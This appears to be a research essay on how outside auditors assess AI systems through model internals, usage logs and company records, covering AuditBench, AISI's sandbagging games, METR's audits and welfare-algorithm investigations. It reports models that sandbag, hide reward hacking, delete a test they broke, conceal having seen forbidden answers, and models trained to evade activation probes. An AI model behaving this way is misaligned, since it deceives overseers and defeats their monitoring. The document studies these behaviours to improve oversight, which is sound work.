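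Apollo Research and AVERI want evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The Mythos Preview findings do not support such a strong claim, because most turns showed no awareness and suppressing it had a fairly modest effect. But testers who saw only the model's answers could not have discovered this and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its next model of this class, Mythos 5, also showed a significant rate of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always verbalise.

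### Teams that searched for a secret

To compare different kinds of access, researchers need models whose hidden behavior they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained one to conceal that it was reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how its developers grade it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors detected the hidden objective.

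The team that failed could only query the model, while the three successful teams had its weights and its training data. The result therefore doesn't show how much white-box access helped, since auditors can find a planted objective in the training data without examining activations. Because only one team failed, it is also hard to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill.

AISI's sandbagging games were less encouraging for white-box access, since the blue team did badly in the first round even though it could examine activations. The team had built probes for deception by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and then giving it true and false statements. Probe scores were high across many tests for Cedar, a sandbagging model, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. It reported that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be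 deployed. Taylor and colleagues later established that the probe had correctly flagged Cedar.

The blue team had reason to be cautious. The red team had expected its models' double negatives to set off the probes, and they did, even on an honest model. Another honest model looked suspicious because the blue team had compared its scores with too small a sample of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger sample. The probes did not detect the sandbagging in Oak, the second sandbagger. This did not mislead the blue team, because it had told Oak to underperform and noticed that the probe scores did not rise.

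After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features that people can try to label. These revealed some suspicious features, but it was unclear whether a team that did not know the answers could have used them without wrongly flagging honest models. None of these tools worked as well as training on a correct demonstration. This evidence suggests that a tester who can choose only one form of deeper access would do better to ask for fine-tuning than for activations.

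### AuditBench's 56 models

Human teams cannot repeat a search once they know the hidden behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and reran the search with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them not to confess. Some versions flattered every user, others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and others gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

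The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every set-up and had one additional tool in most of them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set-up. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | What it does | Successful runs |
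|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Ready-made test conversations | The agent reads the results of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
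| Honesty steering | The agent sees how the model answers when its activations are pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes a varied set of prompts for the tool. The helper seems to account for most of the improvement, because the same three tools without it did no better than chat alone. The three best tools overall did not use activations.

The five white-box tools helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had taught half of their models the hidden behaviour through documents that described it, and the other half through example conversations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On document-trained models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training,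 no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Text completion and prefilling with a helper did better, each succeeding in 15 runs. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that praised Anthropic's staff. User sampling did help, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then knew what to investigate.

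The agent caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering failed differently, because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those instead of the real ones. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same internals.

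Better tools might help too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using their activation translator outperformed the alternatives on an automated test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without the model's training data. AuditBench tested earlier tools on many more models, so the two findings don't conflict, but AuditBench's ranking may change as tools improve.

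AuditBench also does not show that ordinary chat access is enough. Public chat services do not usually let people write outside the chat format or have the model generate the user's next message. An outside tester would need the developer to provide less restricted access, but not access to activations. Developers who worry about their weights leaking could offer this fairly easily, and on AuditBench it helped more than any white-box tool.

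Researchers planted all these behaviours through narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than problems that emerge more gradually. Their main results also come from a single base model. No one knows which of their training methods best resembles how a future frontier model might come to hide something.

### How much an internal reading can prove

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully understand how neural networks work and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction a year earlier. Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey judges the tools not yet reliable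 enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey's reason for the change is partly the same concern that Apollo Research and AVERI raised. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Internal monitoring is therefore becoming more necessary before the methods are ready. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

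Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag nine deceptive answers and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. The probe is still useful to an auditor who can investigate each flag, because about 1,000 answers are much easier to read than 100,000. But the auditor can infer almost nothing about how often the model deceives people from the number of flags alone.

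Two tools can also disagree about the same activations. In one training task, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to fix failing software tests without changing the test files, and the model deleted a different test that its changes had broken. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders showed features related to breaking rules but none related to a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer's output and suggested that the autoencoders might be too small. Anthropic may be right, but it did not test whether the apparent thoughts about grading had influenced the model's actions.

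Internal evidence is most convincing when it fits a sequence of events that an auditor can check. In another episode, Anthropic told Mythos Preview not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. The model's search was too broad, and the answer appeared. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer was visible, as did features related to avoiding suspicion when the model made its estimate look less precise than it was. The model's written reasoning supported this interpretation. An auditor could use such a record to distinguish the accidental search from the cover-up that followed.

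Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but buyers can check such a claim by looking at what the model did each time the probe fired.

An auditor learns much less when the tools find nothing. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Casper and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a thorough understanding of a model's calculations could provide evidence that a failure will not occur, which no finite number of queries can do without further assumptions. They acknowledge that nobody has managed this for large models, and it looks more distant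 since Anthropic changed its priorities. For now, Nanda's view fits the evidence better. Cedar's probe was right but Oak's was useless, and a tester who examined only Oak might have been reassured by its low scores.

A developer could also deliberately make a model's internals look free of problems. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade detectors that read activations, and barred their own red team from doing so. A developer might cause the same problem unintentionally by using a probe's scores during training, which teaches the model to avoid triggering the probe. An auditor relying on a probe should ask whether the developer trained the model against it or a similar one, and should keep some probes secret.

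## Usage logs, documents and other company records

AI companies know things about their systems that a test of the model cannot reveal, such as how many users have talked to a chatbot about suicide and what an AI agent did on the company's own computers last month. This information is in user conversations, test results, incident reports and other internal records. Harms auditors want these records to find out whom a system has injured and how often. Frontier testers want to know what the newest models do inside the company, often before the public has heard of those models.

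The two groups have started to make this request together. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on AI companies to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Miranda Bogen of CDT signed it, as did Charles Foster of METR. The signatories want evaluators to examine serious incidents of real-world harm as well as the systems. But they make an exception for customers' sensitive data, which would include many of the conversations a harms auditor most wants to read.

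The overlap also appears in what frontier auditors now count as a risk. Brundage and colleagues include AI addiction and the facilitation of self-harm alongside cyberattacks and model theft.

### Summaries of private conversations

Usage logs record real users' inputs and the system's responses, or the actions of AI agents. For a chatbot, they are the closest equivalent to a hiring tool's record of its decisions. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so companies rarely let outsiders read the logs. Some companies instead publish statistics that software extracts from the logs.

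Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, is the best-known system of this kind. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A language model then gives each group a title and a summary and sorts the groups into broader ones. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a final automated check removes summaries that still reveal something private.

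Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother Daniel, a bus driver in Leeds, has stopped sleeping and believes his passengers are following him. Clio might summarize this as a request for advice about a relative's paranoid beliefs. An analyst would see only a group with a title like "supporting a family member with mental illness" and the number of conversations in it. The analyst could tell that such requests are common, but not whether the chatbot told her to call a doctor. To find that out, the analyst would have to run Clio again with a question about the chatbot's answers.

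Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is more reassuring about common topics than about rare harms, because the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides small groups. If the minimum were 500 users, a failure that injured 200 people would either disappear from the results or be merged into a broader group.

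In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers write questions to be answered from logs of Claude conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the participants were research groups at Stanford and Oxford and METR, which tests frontier models. Each group had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A system called Anthropic Insights applied the researchers' questions to the conversations inside Anthropic, and only aggregate findings left the company.

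The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and could then revise them. Anthropic says it gave technical help and checked the proposals for legal risk, but did not steer them based on whether the findings would make it look good. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions.

The trial run is useful because anyone can read the WildChat conversations and compare them with the system's results. The researchers couldn't do this with the Claude conversations, so they would probably have missed any mistakes the system made there but not on WildChat.

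### OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT use and distress

OpenAI has mostly chosen its own categories for usage data. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025 by its researchers and academic colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. The study excluded deleted chats, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and users who gave their age as under 18, so an auditor concerned about harm to teenagers would learn very little from it.

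Earlier that year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had looked for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They also ran a 28-day trial with almost 1,000 people. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users, and participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness. The trial did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Logs don't record how people feel after they close the app, but linking logs to surveys starts to provide that information.

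OpenAI published figures on users in distress in October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. These groups may overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the percentages correspond to at least 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million who expressed suicidal intent.

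Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a much smaller share than the 0.07% of users who show them. Both figures can be right. If every user sent 50 messages a week, 100,000 users would send 5 million. Of those messages, 500 would show signs of psychosis or mania, or about seven for each of the 70 users affected. OpenAI published both figures, but a company could make the problem look small by quoting only the share of messages, or seek credit for candour by quoting the share of users.

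An outsider has no way to check the classifier itself. If *p* is the true share of users with the problem, *s* is the share of them that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other users that it wrongly flags, then:

reported share = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If the classifier catches 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 of the others, a reported share of 0.07% means a true share of about 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If it catches only half of the affected users and wrongly flags no one, the true share is 0.14%, or about 1.1 million people. To choose between these estimates, an auditor would need the classifier's error rates, and clinicians would have to read a sample of conversations, including ones the classifier did not flag.

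Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate its chatbot's responses agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. The definition can matter even more than the classifier. epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share that counted as mental health use depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined it. The share was 0.21% when they required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem. A company that sets the definition privately can change its headline figure substantially without reporting anything false.

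This arrangement frustrates harms auditors. In Europe some researchers have a legal right to data from large online platforms, but most people who study chatbots depend on what companies offer or what users make public. Users choose which conversations to share, so public collections probably leave out many of the most painful ones. People who say a chatbot harmed them sometimes give researchers their transcripts. Researchers can see from these how a conversation went wrong, but not how often that happens. The Center for Humane Technology accepts that the privacy concerns are significant but argues that leaving the data solely with AI companies is riskier. Tech Policy Press's *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* blames the companies' "intentional opacity" for much of the lack of knowledge.

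### Transluce's simulated users

One way around the privacy problem is to use the logs only to build a better test. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, did this in an evaluation, published in August 2026, of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis.

According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce did not have the chats themselves. It does not credit Google DeepMind with usage data, but all three companies gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs, the developer connections that most outside evaluators test.

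Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult edge cases. These simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

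The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with tasks such as creative writing when the details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. The consumer apps showed banners pointing to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer than the APIs. The older models were no longer available in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and their scores may not match what users experienced at the time.

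These percentages describe Transluce's simulated users, not the public. If a chatbot reinforces delusions in 10% of simulated conversations, it doesn't follow that it does so each week for 56,000 of the 560,000 ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania, because real users may be easier or harder cases than the simulated ones and may talk for months. The simulation is much better for comparing models, because Transluce could send the same simulated person to each of them.

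Transluce published a template of its agreements with the three companies. It also published the transcripts, the judges' results and a dataset describing the usage patterns, so other researchers can dispute its scoring. But nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can compare the patterns with the conversations they came from. If the scans missed a common kind of crisis, the simulations would probably leave it out too.

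### Model cards, data descriptions, test results and incident reports

Companies can hand over documents more easily than conversations, and auditors use the documents mainly to trace a problem back to a decision. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, stating the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. AI companies now publish longer versions, often called system cards, with their most capable models.

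| Document | What an auditor can trace with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Which version the developer tested, and for which uses | Whether customers use the model that way |
| Description of training data | Missing groups, copied test questions, doubtful sources | Which behaviour the model learned from them |
| Internal test results | Tests that the company ran but did not publish | Tests that it never ran |
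| Incident report | What happened, who noticed and what the company changed | Incidents that nobody noticed |

A description of a model's training data can change how auditors interpret a test score. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but the records show that 40 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If the model got all 40 right, it answered 50 of the other 60 correctly, so its score on questions it had not seen is 83%. A frontier tester would make this correction to avoid overestimating a dangerous ability. A harms auditor might make it for a medical chatbot whose maker advertises the 90% score.

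Internal test results help auditors detect selective reporting. If a company ran ten fairness tests and published only the seven that its product passed, every published figure could be accurate. An auditor who saw the full list would ask about the other three.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, measures how much of this material companies disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly because the researchers changed some of the questions, which made the test harder, and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release, including how people use their models. Companies get credit for disclosing information, but the researchers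 don't confirm that it is true.

Frontier testers are most interested in records of models that the public cannot use yet. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They recommend that whenever developers start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report arguing why this is safe. A system card released with the product would come too late to make that case.

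### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews show what changes when an auditor can examine the information a company's report is based on.

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could automate research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and later updated its review in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic had relied substantially on internal tests, its own monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its staff. The public saw only summaries of the results, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic had good reason to leave the rest out. METR had seen some of the evidence through other work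 with the company.

METR also identified weaknesses in the staff survey. People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial of experienced programmers, participants believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The models have improved a lot since then, but an auditor who receives only the average answer to such a survey still can't tell how far to trust it.

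In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

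The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

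### METR's audit of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for a project that did not depend on a product release. Each company also gave METR non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

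METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity:

- For means, METR tested what the agents could do. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, along with the companies' accounts of how their staff used agents.
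- For motive, it examined incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions or deceived someone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that these came from public system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests.
- For opportunity, it considered whether a harmful attempt could succeed against each company's safeguards, which required information about monitoring that outsiders do not have.

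METR wrote a private report for each participant. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected this to change within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

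A tester with access only to the models could have studied the means and some of the motive. Opportunity depends on what the company lets its agents do and who monitors them, so METR needed the company's records. This is a strong argument for auditing companies as well as models.

METR still relied on the companies' word for some of the evidence. It thought monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements was wrong, METR would have been too confident in the monitoring.

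METR was unusually open about the terms. The companies could not approve or block the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Participants received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

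Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. All four companies in the report stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began the process and left. New York's hiring law has a similar problem, since an employer that gets a bad audit result might not post it.

METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it avoided inviting safety comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The report is therefore better evidence about industry-wide risk than about whether any one company is careless.

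### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next large project looked at a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

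METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period.

Using the index, METR estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, and by 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A reader with only the index can see that progress has probably accelerated, but would struggle to explain why METR settled on a factor of two or on 80%.

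METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes the computing power devoted to each area of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. He thinks METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

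Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a sensible reason to withhold training data from a report about how fast AI is advancing, since publishing the data could speed up the progress METR was measuring. Withholding it could also protect Anthropic's position against competitors, and outsiders cannot tell from the redacted report how much each motive mattered.

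METR could at least disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them significantly. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they removed. The terms of its recent work with Anthropic and the other companies differ in ways that affect how to read the results:

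| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May | Internal models, raw reasoning, information on internal use and monitoring | Disclosure of their own information; silent withdrawal; no veto over the public report |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction of any part |
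| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |

A report without redactions can rest on less evidence than one with many. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on a document that Anthropic had written, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing. The November assessment drew on far more evidence, but the public can see much less of it.

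### Records chosen by the company under audit

Harms auditors and frontier testers are both vulnerable because they rely on records the company controls. The company decides what to log, how long to keep it and what counts as an incident, and it usually selects and describes what the auditor receives. Clio's summaries, system cards and answers to METR's questions all come from the company being examined. This can mislead an auditor even if the company doesn't lie, because its staff may have the same blind spots that caused the problem.

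Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, ranked by how much auditors rely on the company's statements. At the lowest level, which the researchers call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information the company provides. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the researchers consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

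An auditor can reduce the risk of a misleading selection by choosing which records to read. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports, 50 of them serious, and offers the auditor 60. If the company picks the 60, it can leave out all the serious ones. If the auditor picks them at random from the full list, the chance of missing all 50 is about 4%. Random sampling also works for conversations, if the auditor has a secure way to read or analyze them.

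Random selection does nothing about incidents that the company never recorded, but an auditor with two separate sources can estimate how many there were. Suppose users complained about 40 incidents, an automated monitor flagged 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all incidents, its 30 flags imply a total of about 100:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

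The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 would be missing from both. This estimate holds only if the sources are independent. If users and the monitor both tend to notice the most obvious incidents, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

Embedded evaluators can also look for evidence themselves instead of waiting for the company to send it. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had done similar work at OpenAI, with similar results. A written description of the monitoring systems would probably not have included flaws the companies did not know about.

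Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to see that material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public, though the November assessment suggests that the public may mostly get the conclusions.

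Even with complete access, an auditor would have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A financial auditor can check whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Chatbot auditors have a milder version of this problem because researchers still disagree about which conversations count as mental health use.

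## Why neither kind of access replaces the other

Few auditors get both a model's internals and the records of its use, and neither can replace the other. An auditor who understood a model completely would still need outcome data, even though the model produces the outcomes, and one with years of clean records would still have reason to look inside the model. Two Dutch cities that opened their welfare systems to journalists show what each kind of evidence adds.

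### One model at two employers

If a hiring model's score is just an applicant's years of experience plus 0.4 times their test mark, an auditor who has read the model knows exactly how it will score anyone.

Two employers buy the model, and each receives applications from 100 women and 100 men. The first interviews everyone who scores at least 5, while the second requires at least 8. The second also recruits in a trade where many women have taken career breaks, so the women who apply there have less experience.

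| | Interviews with a cut-off of 5 | Interviews with a cut-off of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First employer's applicants | 60 women, 60 men | 20 women, 30 men |
| Second employer's applicants | 30 women, 50 men | 10 women, 20 men |

The first employer's impact ratio is 1 and the second's is 0.5. The applicants and the cut-offs both contribute to the difference. If the first employer raised its cut-off to 8, its ratio would fall to 0.67. If the second lowered its cut-off to 5, its ratio would rise only to 0.6. The auditor could not have worked out any of these ratios from the model alone.

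To run the model on each employer's applicants, the auditor would need the applicants' experience, marks and sex, and the employer's cut-off, which make up most of an outcome file. The run would also show what the model should have recommended, which may differ from what the employer did if a recruiter overruled the tool or an application form recorded part-time years as zero.

Reading the model is still useful. The auditor would see at once that it deducts a point for every missing year, and could warn both employers about career breaks before anyone applied.

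*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even experts miss simple mistakes. Heartbleed, a flaw that threatened the security of most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Reading code alone also doesn't show how a program interacts with its environment, such as the other software on the computer. And when a system learns from data, the code shows how it learns but not the rule it has learned.

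White-box access resolves the last of these objections, because a model's weights contain the learned rule, but not the objection about the environment, which in the hiring example includes the applicants and the cut-offs. Kroll and colleagues also point out that people can examine nondiscrimination only by comparing many individuals.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand or govern it. They describe image-recognition systems that made offensive mistakes about Black people, and whose engineers could not say precisely where the problem lay despite total access to the design. They also note that a disclosed algorithm and its training data may not describe the system after it changes. They would rather study the whole system, including the people and institutions that use the software. A file of decisions also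 shows only one part of that system, so their argument doesn't support relying on outcome data.

### A clean record and a hidden fault

Suppose two AI agents that approve a company's payments to suppliers give the same answer to every invoice in the first year's log. One of them would pay the wrong account if an invoice combined a foreign currency with a backdated credit note, but no such invoice arrived that year. Because their records are identical, no analysis of those records could tell the agents apart.

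A clean first year would not be surprising. If one invoice in two million has this combination and the company processes 500,000 a year, there is a 78% chance that it will see none in the first year. A fault that only a market crash would trigger could be worse, because every company using the agent might encounter it on the same day after years without a problem. Kroll and colleagues also warn that people can rewrite a log afterwards, so it may show fewer problems than there were.

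A medical radiation machine went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed it to give unsafe doses, causing six accidents and three deaths. Before the first accident, its safety record would have been as good as that of a machine without the bug. Even after several accidents, overconfident engineers and operators failed to recognise the problem.

An auditor can find such a fault in ordinary software by searching the code for places where the program treats some inputs differently, then testing one input of each kind. In the payment example, an auditor who found a line of code about backdated credit notes would know which invoice to try.

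A large language model has no such line of code to find. Testers can search with gradients, fine-tuning and probes, but the experiments with planted objectives showed how easily such searches can fail. Inspection can also miss faults in ordinary code. Back doors in Juniper's network security products went undetected for years despite significant expert review. The possibility of hidden faults is therefore a good reason to look inside a model, but looking may not reveal them.

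### Rotterdam released the model but not the results

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine learning model to help choose whom to investigate for breaking the rules. The model combined 315 pieces of information about each person into a risk score, and each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system and analysed it with WIRED magazine. The city handed over the code, internal reports and eventually the model itself. It refused on privacy grounds to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of a web page of charts. The data covered 12,707 people but did not name them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

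| Evidence | What the journalists learned |
|---|---|
| The model, run on altered copies of the records | Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made the model flag about 2.2 times as many people |
| The training records | They included 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880 |
| The way the city coded its inputs | A favourable comment from a caseworker had the same effect as an unfavourable one |
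| Internal performance reports | The model was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud |
| The result of each person's investigation | Nothing, because the city would not release it |

The shortage of young people mattered because age affected the score more than any other input, and the model gave younger people higher scores. Querying the model would have shown the journalists the high scores but not how few examples those scores were based on.

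Running the model on altered records also helped separate causes that a file of decisions would have mixed together. Parents' share of the people with high-risk scores was about 1.7 times what would be expected. When the journalists changed only the number of children, the ratio for parents with one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship. This experiment needed only a way to send inputs to the model, but outsiders couldn't do that until they had the model file.

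The journalists still could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. They knew that it gave women higher scores, for example, but not whether investigators found more violations among women. The records also came from people the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken the rules, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients, so the model would have flagged different numbers of people in the city as a whole.

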